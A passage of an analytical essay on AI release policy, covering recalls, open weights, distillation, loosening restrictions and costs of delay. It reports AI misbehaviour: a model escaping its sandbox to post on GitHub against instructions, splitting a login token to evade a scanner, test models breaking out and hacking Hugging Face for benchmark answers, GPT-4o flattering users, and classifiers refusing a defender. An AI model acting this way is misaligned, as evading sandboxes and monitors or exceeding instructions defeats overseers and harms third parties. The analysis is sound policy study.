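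The episode is good evidence that a developer can switch off a hosted model within hours. It is much weaker evidence about *d*, because Anthropic did not choose this recall. The company and the government disagreed about whether the same report showed any danger. A developer that promises to withdraw a model "if it proves dangerous" will usually decide for itself whether the model is dangerous, with a lot of revenue at stake.

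Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score each bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. For the worst class, Anthropic proposes to start countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. An agreed scale could raise *d* by settling in advance what evidence justifies a recall. It might also have prevented the June shutdown, since a bypass would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could already do what it allows.

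### Repairing instead of withdrawing

A developer that hosts its model can also change it without withdrawing it. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. An update had made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company started the update on Thursday, April 24 and finished it on Friday. It watched early use over the next two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in general use for four or five days.

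The update had looked good in OpenAI's tests, and a small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and went ahead. One change was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The flattery therefore raised user approval, which OpenAI was using to check for faults. Two days of wide use exposed the problem that the laboratory tests and small trial had missed, which fits Gans's argument that people discover some harms only through adoption.

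Once OpenAI had noticed the problem, *c* was high because the flattering model ran on its own servers and the previous version was ready to replace it. Anthropic also had older models to fall back on in June 2026, but it needed more than two weeks to train a classifier and satisfy the government. A developer with no earlier version, or whose earlier version has the same fault, would have to either leave the fault in place or leave its users without a model.

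### What a shutdown leaves behind

Switching a model off prevents its next answer. Attackers still have the data they stole with its help, and anyone who saved the code it wrote can go on running it. Anthropic's 30-day record of Fable's traffic helps the company find out what people did with the model, so it can warn victims, but it can't reverse an attack. (The benefits last too. A software flaw that a defender found and repaired with Mythos during those three days in June stayed repaired.)

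This makes *c* depend heavily on the type of harm. Withdrawing a model takes away most of what it gave a fraudster who needs it to write new messages every day, but nothing from someone who needed it once, for a difficult step in planning an attack. For harms of the second kind, which are often the ones that worry developers most, *r* may be close to zero even with a hosted model.

Published methods of getting past safeguards also remain available after a model is shut down. The developer can train a classifier to recognise a known method, which then loses most of its usefulness on the developer's own servers. Other companies' models may remain vulnerable until those companies do the same.

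Copying is harder to repair, because a rival that has trained its own model on the original's answers (distillation) keeps the benefit after the original goes offline. On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot, a Chinese company, had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model" (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). CyberScoop notes that he did not explain how the government knew. According to Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, Moonshot had introduced Kimi K3 on July 16 and said it performed "competitively" with Fable 5.

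By July 16, the public had been able to use Fable for about 18 days in total, three of them before the suspension. If the accusation is true and Moonshot worked from the public version, a rival needed less than three weeks of ordinary access to learn something useful from the model, and few recalls would come soon enough to prevent that.

*Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot then published K3's full weights. Whatever K3 learned from Fable is now in files that neither Anthropic nor Moonshot can withdraw. Another company's decision can therefore make a hosted release partly irreversible, and a developer that estimates *r* from its own controls alone will overestimate it.

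The damage is limited in two ways. First, Moonshot would presumably have built a strong model anyway, so distillation may only have brought K3's abilities forward by some months. Second, a rival can copy only the answers it gets. British and American government testers found K3 far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes this as consistent with the accusation. Fable's classifiers passed cybersecurity requests to an older model, so a company harvesting its answers would have collected many good examples of coding and few of hacking. If that happened, the safeguards protected against copying as well as direct misuse.

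### When people depend on the model

OpenAI found it much harder to remove GPT-4o itself than to remove the April update. When it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it retired several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, called the loss of the old model the biggest complaint he saw about the launch. Within a week, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, but not for free users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

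The company tried again five months later, announcing on January 29, 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day by then. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this could still be about 100,000 people. Some of them were using OpenAI's paid interface for programmers, which still offered GPT-4o, to train replacements on their own computers. Such distillation by hobbyists would frustrate a recall in the same way as distillation by a rival.

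*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 social media posts from the protest to see what people said they were losing. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something close to it. About 13% described practical dependence, such as a business that had built its work around GPT-4o. The posts came from people who were already protesting, so the figures do not show how common either was among ChatGPT's users. They do show that people can resist a recall for quite different reasons.

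OpenAI withdrew the April update after less than a week of use, whereas GPT-4o had been available for fifteen months when the company removed it in August. OpenAI had the same technical control in both cases, but by August many more people had arranged part of their lives or work around what it was removing. OpenAI removed GPT-4o to replace it with a newer product, and might well have kept it withdrawn if the model had been an urgent danger. Still, users may enjoy a fault like flattery. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of successive GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that users attached to an emotionally attuned model may actively oppose its retirement.

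*The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) recommends that developers measure attachment during a release to anticipate the "irreversibility points" after which intervention becomes politically or psychologically infeasible. It also suggests announcing retirements well ahead and temporarily running the old and new models side by side. This is sensible for a planned retirement but of little use in a safety recall, because the harm continues while the old model remains available.

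The same applies to business customers. Forrester's *Total Recall*, an analysis for corporate buyers, judged that the June suspension probably did little damage to large companies because most had not yet built Fable into their products. It warned that a later suspension might come when they had. Even after three days, there was some loss. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost access overnight, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). French politicians used the episode to argue for relying on European companies instead.

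The two-period example treated recall as free. Suppose instead that recalling a dangerous model costs *q* in disruption. There is a 20% chance of having to do it, so releasing is now worth

4 + 6*r* − 0.2*q*,

and waiting to learn the truth is still worth 8. If *q* is 5, the developer needs an *r* above 5/6 to justify immediate release. If *q* is 10, as much as a safe model earns in a whole period, even a perfect recall only makes releasing as good as waiting. Because *q* grows as people come to rely on the model, a developer that plans to depend on recall should look hardest for trouble in the first days and weeks.

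### Copies that nobody can call back

For open weights, *c* is close to zero, because downloaded copies run without contact with the developer. The developer can take down its download page, publish a corrected version or tighten the licence for future users, but none of this changes the copies people already have or the versions they have made from them. Noticing harm quickly therefore makes little difference, because the developer cannot switch those copies off.

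Governments also have little power to withdraw a model once its weights are published. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that American export rules have so far exempted open-weight models because nobody can practically contain their distribution after publication. The UK's AI Security Institute calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer that wants to publish weights responsibly therefore has to find out before release how dangerous the model could become in other hands, or make it less capable of harm.

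OpenAI took the first course with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models released in August 2025. It had planned to release them earlier that summer, but in July it postponed the release to run more safety tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to do what an attacker would do after downloading the model. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web during training. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles.

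The altered gpt-oss model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below "High", the capability level at which the company's rules call for stronger safeguards. It might slightly increase what people could do in biology compared with other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the same level. An internal safety group reviewed the work, and the results contributed to the decision to release.

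In summer 2025, OpenAI tested what skilled people could do with the gpt-oss weights, using its own training methods, which few attackers could match at the time. This is a far better test for open weights than asking whether the published model refuses dangerous requests, since a user can train the refusals away. But the weights will be available indefinitely, and training methods get cheaper. Someone in 2028 may be able to combine gpt-oss with tools that did not exist when OpenAI tested it. A developer that can't recall a model needs a safety margin for such advances, and nobody knows how large it should be.

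In October 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3 that it had tried to make less capable of harm. During development it had noticed that the model kept improving at finding and exploiting software flaws, although no one had intended to train that skill. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage where the model learns by trial and error. It removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

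Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, in which a model has three attempts to write a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
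| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals lowered the model's score by 9.5 points. Without them it would have gained about 57 points over K3, so they prevented roughly a sixth of the improvement. That is a modest reduction, and a model that solves four-fifths of such tasks is a serious hacking tool. But the removals kept the released model from beating DeepSeek's on this test, which matters under Moonshot's own criterion that its open weights should not extend the limits of what freely available models can do.

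The comparison covers only the model as Moonshot trained it. It does not measure how much of the lost skill a user could restore by training the published weights on security material, which OpenAI's method was designed to measure. A developer could combine the two approaches by removing the data and then having its own experts try to restore the skill. Moonshot said it did not cut more because defenders also need these abilities, for example to check code that nobody has reviewed in years.

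Precautions of this kind reduce the harm a dangerous model can do, or the chance that it is dangerous, but they leave *r* at about zero. In the two-period example, reducing the harm by a third, from 30 to 20 per period, would make an irreversible release exactly as good as waiting to learn the truth. Removing hazardous training data could in principle reduce harm that much, but nobody knows how to convert points on a hacking test into harm in the world.

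Moonshot also offers its models on its own servers before it publishes the weights. K3 was available there from July 16, with the weights due by July 27, and K3.1 Pro from October 23, with the weights due by November 4. During those eleven or twelve days, the company can still decide to withhold the weights. OpenAI noticed within two days of general use that GPT-4o had become too flattering, and Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards within three days. A developer can therefore catch some serious faults during a short hosted period, if it is looking for them and is prepared to miss its publication date.

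### What a developer can take back at each step

The table assumes that the developer has noticed the harm and wants to act.

| Step of access | What the developer can reverse | What it cannot reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The model's operation and its access to company systems, at once | Damage the model has already done there, and any copy of the weights that a thief has taken |
| Limited release | Access for any of the selected organisations, with few people affected | Attacks by a user who slipped through the vetting, and the results and methods that users have kept |
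| General release, first days | Access for everyone within hours, or a faulty version within about a day if an earlier one is ready | Completed attacks, saved answers, published bypass methods, and rival models trained on the answers |
| General release, after months of use | The same access, at a much higher cost to customers and perhaps against their protests | All of the above, plus the work people have built around the model and their trust that it will stay |
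| Open weights, smaller versions only | The decision to publish the larger versions | Every version already published |
| Open weights, full model | The developer's own download page and hosted service | Every downloaded copy, and every altered version that users make from it |

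## Are precautionary restrictions loosened when the evidence allows?

Premise 3 of the asymmetry argument is that a developer can loosen its restrictions if the model turns out to be safe. Let *s* be the chance that it never loosens them even then. In the two-period example, waiting beats an irreversible release only if *s* is below one half, and beats a release with a half-effective recall only if *s* is below one eighth. Loosening late also makes waiting less valuable. If a developer lets a share *f* of the second period pass before acting on good news, waiting is worth 8(1 − *f*), so a delay of half the period has the same effect as an even chance that the restriction is permanent.

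OpenAI and Anthropic have each imposed and then revised restrictions publicly enough for outsiders to follow what happened.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but at first published only the smallest version because it worried that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news and similar deceptive text. It also withheld the code and training data, Synced (2019) reported. OpenAI released the weights of the largest version on November 5, 264 days after the announcement according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*.

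In August 2019, OpenAI published the second-largest version of GPT-2 and a first report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The findings by then were mostly discouraging. Researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. OpenAI thought that software for detecting machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate, but existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s.

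Little of this had improved by November. OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. But two findings favoured release. Readers rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the version already public, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

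The restriction ended mainly because OpenAI had planned to end it. In August the company had said it would publish the largest version within a few months unless a partner's findings or actual misuse gave it reason not to. The plan also made the restriction last somewhat too long. Other groups released larger language models between August and November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule so that the field would have a complete staged release to study. For up to eleven weeks, it was withholding the model more to set an example than to prevent misuse. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the AI community would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and might have to create them.

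OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so the pressure to publish came mostly from other researchers. By August the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. AI researchers also expect one another to publish the software behind their papers. Shevlane's doctoral study *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on 42 interviews, found that people who tried to change this custom because of the risks met resistance from the research community.

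### ASL-3 and Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution and said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold for requiring them. Its rules called for these safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, once a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established whether Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the safeguards partly to have them working before it needed them. The safeguard users would notice was a set of misuse classifiers, which at first screened only for work on biological weapons.

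This condition is hard to meet because, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains, the closer a model comes to the threshold, the longer it takes to work out which side it is on. A developer takes this sort of precaution only when a model is close, so it should expect a slow answer, and newer models may arrive first. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 four months after Opus 4. By September 2026 it had judged that Mythos 5.1 could give the kind of help with chemical and biological weapons that the threshold describes, so whether Opus 4 had needed the safeguards was mostly of historical interest.

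Anthropic made the restriction lighter by improving the classifiers. When it launched Sonnet 4.5, it reported half as many false alarms as when Opus 4 came out, and a tenth as many as when it first described the system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that the original research system had raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, while a redesigned one refused 0.05% of them during a month of real Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

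For most users that is nearly as good as removing the restriction, and Anthropic achieved it without settling the question about Opus 4. A few people could still be burdened much more heavily than the average user, since a virologist asks many more borderline questions than most people. Anthropic offered vetted organisations exemptions from some of the classifiers.

### ChatGPT and mental health

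OpenAI tightened its mental-health restrictions on ChatGPT in 2025 and announced within weeks that it would relax them. In late August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI made the chatbot more guarded, began sending conversations that showed acute distress to slower models that reason before answering, and introduced parental controls.

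On October 14, seven weeks after the lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. He said OpenAI had now mitigated the serious issues and could relax the restrictions in most cases. A version with more of the personality that people had liked in GPT-4o would follow within weeks, and erotica for verified adults in December. (OpenAI later postponed the erotica.)

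Altman's post contained no figures, but OpenAI published some on October 27. It estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Among 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. It also reported that a recent update had reduced unsatisfactory answers in difficult mental health conversations by 65% to 80%.

This is evidence of improvement, although OpenAI set the standard by which its own model was judged. It does not show that a more GPT-4o-like personality would be safe for the same people. Commercial pressure is easier to see here than in the GPT-2 or ASL-3 cases, since the drawback Altman gave for the restrictions was that people enjoyed the product less.

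### Claude Mythos

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos inside the company on February 24, 2026. It first spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour, which it had never done before, because it was worried about damage to its own systems. In testing, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not make this version, Mythos Preview, generally available. It said its safety policy did not require it to hold the model back.

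Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, access to a restricted model for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company would release models of the same class more widely only after it made progress on safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to refine these safeguards on a less risky Opus model.

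On June 2, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and called the model's safeguards robust enough.

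Anthropic has not publicly explained what changed in that week. Its final test results may have come in, or the June 2 announcement may have described the situation some weeks earlier. Anthropic may also have lowered its standard. It said it wanted to release the model "both safely and quickly", and it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing the model publicly, in less than three months. The disputed bypass behind the June suspension came within three days of the release.

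Anthropic widened access because of its new safeguards. The limited release had not shown that the model was less dangerous than Anthropic had feared, and the 10,000 flaws suggest the opposite.

It also widened access only partly. With its classifiers on, Fable 5 performs about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic. So the public got a Mythos-class model 63 days after the April announcement, but without the cybersecurity ability that had led Anthropic to withhold it. Anthropic still warns users of Fable 5.2, released in November, to expect frequent switches to a weaker model during routine security work. Professionals can apply for fuller access, which Anthropic has offered at three levels since October 6.

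The restriction on biology has loosened further. Anthropic accepted a very broad block at launch because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the rules that define dangerous biology, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. Fifty-nine days after the launch, on August 7, Anthropic announced the resulting 85% cut in blocked biology requests.

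People asking about symptoms or lab results gained the most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic still recommends against using Fable models for professional biology research. The company checked that the new classifier would "generally" still catch harmful and dual-use requests. But the announcement includes no miss rate to compare with the 85%, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier became more accurate or just more lenient.

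### Why restrictions stick

If a developer releases a dangerous model, people will blame the developer for the harm. But a patient whose treatment arrives a year late because the developer withheld a safe model will probably never know that the model could have helped. The employees who decide on a release therefore risk more by approving it than by asking for another month of tests.

This is less true of misuse classifiers on a public model, because users can see the false alarms and complain. Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on work to develop advanced language models, and Anthropic did not tell users when it took effect. After complaints, Anthropic made the restriction visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that "we made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction, which still applies to a narrow set of tasks in Fable 5.2.

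Developers also get little evidence that a model is safe while they withhold it. OpenAI could look for misuse of GPT-2 in 2019 because the smaller versions were already public. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment*, which argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, adds that full public use helps people understand what a model can do. Good conduct by Glasswing's vetted partners could not provide the evidence that public use would. A developer that requires evidence of safe public use before it allows public use will never loosen its restrictions.

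Exclusive access can be profitable too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* represents a private developer's payoff as its profit minus χ times the harm, where χ is the share of the harm that the developer itself bears. Let *G* be the profit it would gain by loosening, and *H* the additional harm to everyone. The developer loosens if

*G* > χ*H*,

whereas society would want it to loosen if the total benefit to everyone, *B*, is greater than *H*. Suppose that loosening would bring benefits of 10 and harms of 2, but would cost the developer 1 in profit because its current customers pay extra for exclusivity. The developer keeps the restriction, although society would be better off by 8 without it.

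The prices for Mythos seem to be weak evidence of a motive of this kind. After using up their free credits, Glasswing participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced, whereas Fable 5 costs $10 and $50. But Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to the programme, and it would be surprising if 200 organisations brought in more revenue than the general public. The restriction on language-model development fits the theory better. It stops Fable from doing some kinds of work for Anthropic's competitors, so the company has a commercial reason to keep the restriction as well as its stated safety reason, which is to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms.

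### Why restrictions slip

The same inequality can make a developer loosen too early. Suppose that loosening would earn the developer 2 and benefit everyone by 5 in total, but cause harm of 10, of which the developer bears 1. The developer loosens because its gain exceeds its share of the harm, and society loses 5. This is probably the more common situation for a hosted model, since the company earns money when people use it and the victims of a cyberattack are mostly strangers. It can also arise with open weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that a company may publish a model to establish a technical standard or undercut a competitor's product, while other people bear the harm from misuse.

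Developers also hear about false alarms more often than misses. False alarms lead to complaints and cancelled subscriptions every day, while misses are rarer and the developer may never learn of them. After two months without known misuse, a restriction can look unnecessary even if it is the reason there was none. OpenAI's evidence on GPT-2 had this limitation because it came from people using the smaller versions, and the company acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

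Loosening a restriction too early is less serious if the developer can tighten it again. Anthropic did so when it brought Fable 5 back in July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. OpenAI could not do this after it published the weights of the largest GPT-2 model. A developer can therefore reasonably loosen restrictions on a hosted model on weaker evidence than it would need before publishing weights, provided it keeps looking for misuse afterwards.

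### Which danger the cases show

On balance, these cases give more reason to worry about loosening too early than about restrictions that never end. OpenAI had not published any figures when it said it would relax ChatGPT's restrictions, and Anthropic went from lacking adequate safeguards to a general release in a week. This is evidence that both companies acted hastily, though no known disaster followed either decision. OpenAI held GPT-2 back too long, but by at most eleven weeks in a release that took nine months.

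How long a restriction lasts seems to depend on whom it wrongly blocks. Restrictions that affected ordinary paying customers, on emotional conversations and everyday health questions, eased within about two months. Those on virologists and security researchers have lasted longer, and developers have mostly handled these users by vetting individual applicants. The longer restrictions may be justified, because these users' requests are the most dangerous to get wrong. But such users are too few to matter much to revenue, so commercial pressure will not show whether the restrictions are justified. Developers therefore most need to set a date for reviewing the evidence when a restriction affects a small professional group.

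Premise 3 therefore holds in a weaker form. Developers do loosen restrictions, usually within months. They rarely do so because they have found that the model was safe all along, which is the reason given in the premise. More often, they have built a better filter or reached a date they set in advance.

These four cases come from two American companies, which chose to publicise them and supplied most of the evidence. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially kept from the public altogether, but he could count only models that outsiders had heard of. If a company quietly shelved a model that was in fact safe, the restriction would remain fully in place and nobody outside the company would know.

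Even a fair sample of four would prove little. Suppose we count all four restrictions as lifted, even though two survive in part. If the true value of *s* were one half, all four would still be lifted about 6% of the time. When half of the later harm is recallable, a developer needs *s* to be below one eighth. To be 95% confident of that, it would have to see 23 restrictions in a row lifted.

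## What does it cost to hold back a model that was safe to release?

Developers usually lift their restrictions within months, so a false alarm tends to leave people without the model for a period. Premise 5 of the asymmetry argument is that this harm is bearable. In the two-period example, the harm was 2 units, the average gain from releasing at once, plus any permanent loss *k*. Critics of caution think the harm is greater, partly because later access doesn't help people who need the model now, and partly because holding a model back may create new dangers.

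### Losses that later access cannot restore

Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs, but it also delays good ones, and some patients who need them die before approval. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, uses this "drug lag" to argue against the strong form of the precautionary principle, which he takes to demand regulation of any scientifically plausible risk, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that such a rule "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". It would forbid approving a drug that might kill someone, but it would also forbid withholding the drug, because an untreated patient might die.

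Sunstein argues that precaution can do harm in two ways. It can deprive people of a benefit, as when a ban on genetically modified crops keeps more nutritious rice from poor countries. It can also push people towards something worse. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and if strict arsenic limits force a town's water company to close, residents may dig wells that contain more arsenic. AI restrictions can have both effects. A biologist may lose a useful research tool, and a user may switch to an open model with no safeguards after a hosted model refuses a request.

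Sunstein thinks people overlook these forgone benefits because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. That preference is reasonable enough as a kind of insurance, but it doesn't justify the strong precautionary principle, because a developer that withholds a model also risks the health of people who might have benefited.

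The harm could be large. Suppose that general access to a model would make a treatment that saves 6,000 lives a year available two months sooner. Withholding the model for those two months would result in 1,000 deaths, which a later release couldn't undo. In practice the loss is probably much smaller, because clinical trials take years whatever model the researchers use, and a developer can give medical researchers early access while it restricts everyone else. Still, the example shows why *k* can't be assumed to be zero for a model that is good at biology.

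Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. By that standard, releasing a model and holding it back would both be irreversible, and the asymmetry between them would disappear. Sunstein finds two narrower meanings more useful. One concerns option value, and the other concerns things that nothing else can replace, such as an extinct species.

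The asymmetry argument depends only on the first meaning, which counts the benefits lost during a delay against waiting. The second meaning supports caution less, because a patient who dies for lack of a treatment is as irreplaceable as someone who dies in an attack.

Sunstein himself accepts the weak form of the principle. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he recommends paying to keep the option of preventing an irreversible harm when regulators don't know how large or likely it is. He also recommends special precautions against catastrophes. His objection therefore defeats a rule of always restricting when in doubt, but it doesn't defeat the asymmetry argument where premise 5 is true.

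The risks of restricting something and of allowing it are also not always similar in size. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* complains that critics of precaution treat them as if they were. Its example is offshore oil drilling, where the alternative of saving energy carries "no appreciable risk". Few AI releases are that simple. Delaying a slightly better writing assistant by two months would do very little harm, but a model that might help someone make a pathogen might often also help someone else make a vaccine.

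### Faults that appear only in use

OpenAI's main argument against long delays is that developers learn about safety from releases. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers should practice for that moment by treating today's models with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI now gives this as its reason for withholding GPT-2. It has since come to expect a series of steadily more useful systems, and it believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

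OpenAI's early experience gives this some support. After about two years of offering GPT-3 and later models to outside developers, the company reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. It had also found limitations in existing tests of language models and was developing new tests to address them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unattended for very long periods. In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at this stage, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the enclosure meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its work on GitHub.

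In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login token to recover other systems' private answers to a problem. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured failures like these. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a safeguard that checked one action at a time would miss the plan.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only cases that the company judged minor. It then restored limited access.

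This is good evidence that testing misses faults, but it doesn't support an early public release, because OpenAI found these faults during limited, monitored use inside the company. If OpenAI had gone straight from testing to a general release, its customers would have found them instead.

Finding some faults does require many users, however. If a fault appears in one in a million sessions, the developer needs about 3 million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A limited release with 10,000 sessions a day would take 300 days to reach that total, while a public release with 10 million sessions a day would take about seven hours.

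The public release finds the fault sooner, but not after fewer incidents. If the developer then needs two days to respond, about 20 more people will meet the fault, compared with almost certainly nobody in the limited release. For a fault like the flattery in GPT-4o, those 20 incidents are a small price for finding out in a day. If a single incident could kill thousands of people, the developer should much prefer the limited release, in which it would expect one incident every hundred days. (The arithmetic assumes that both groups use the model in the same way, which is unlikely if the developer has vetted the smaller one.)

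OpenAI accepts much of this. It expects that the risks of some future models may be unacceptable even given their benefits. It might then confine a model to trusted users, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself. It thinks that developers, before publishing a model's weights, should consider how a malicious user could alter them. In its account of the long-running model, OpenAI also treats the ability to pause or roll back as a necessary part of learning from use. Its case for iterative deployment therefore supports small steps that a developer can reverse, such as releasing a hosted model to more people sooner. It gives little support for publishing the full weights of a model that the developer does not yet understand.

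### When safeguards refuse a defender

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agent got in through a malicious dataset that made one of the company's machines run the attacker's code. The agent then collected login credentials and moved through several internal groups of servers over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 events.

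Hugging Face first tried to use leading hosted models to work out what had happened. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. To analyse the log, the company had to send the models large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, and the models refused much of the work. Fable had come back online two weeks earlier with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which may have made refusals more likely.

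Hugging Face's team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, so none of the stolen credentials in the log had to leave the company. Using AI, the team finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Hugging Face called its difficulty "the asymmetry problem" because the safeguards on hosted models had delayed the defenders, while no usage policy had restrained the attacker.

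On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, and a more capable prototype. The company had been testing them on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, with their refusals reduced and without the classifiers it uses for public models, to measure their maximum ability. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their programming packages and eventually reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the benchmark.

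The incident shows that a false alarm can hurt someone at a critical moment. But it is only one case, and it doesn't show how many attackers the same safeguards stopped that month. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

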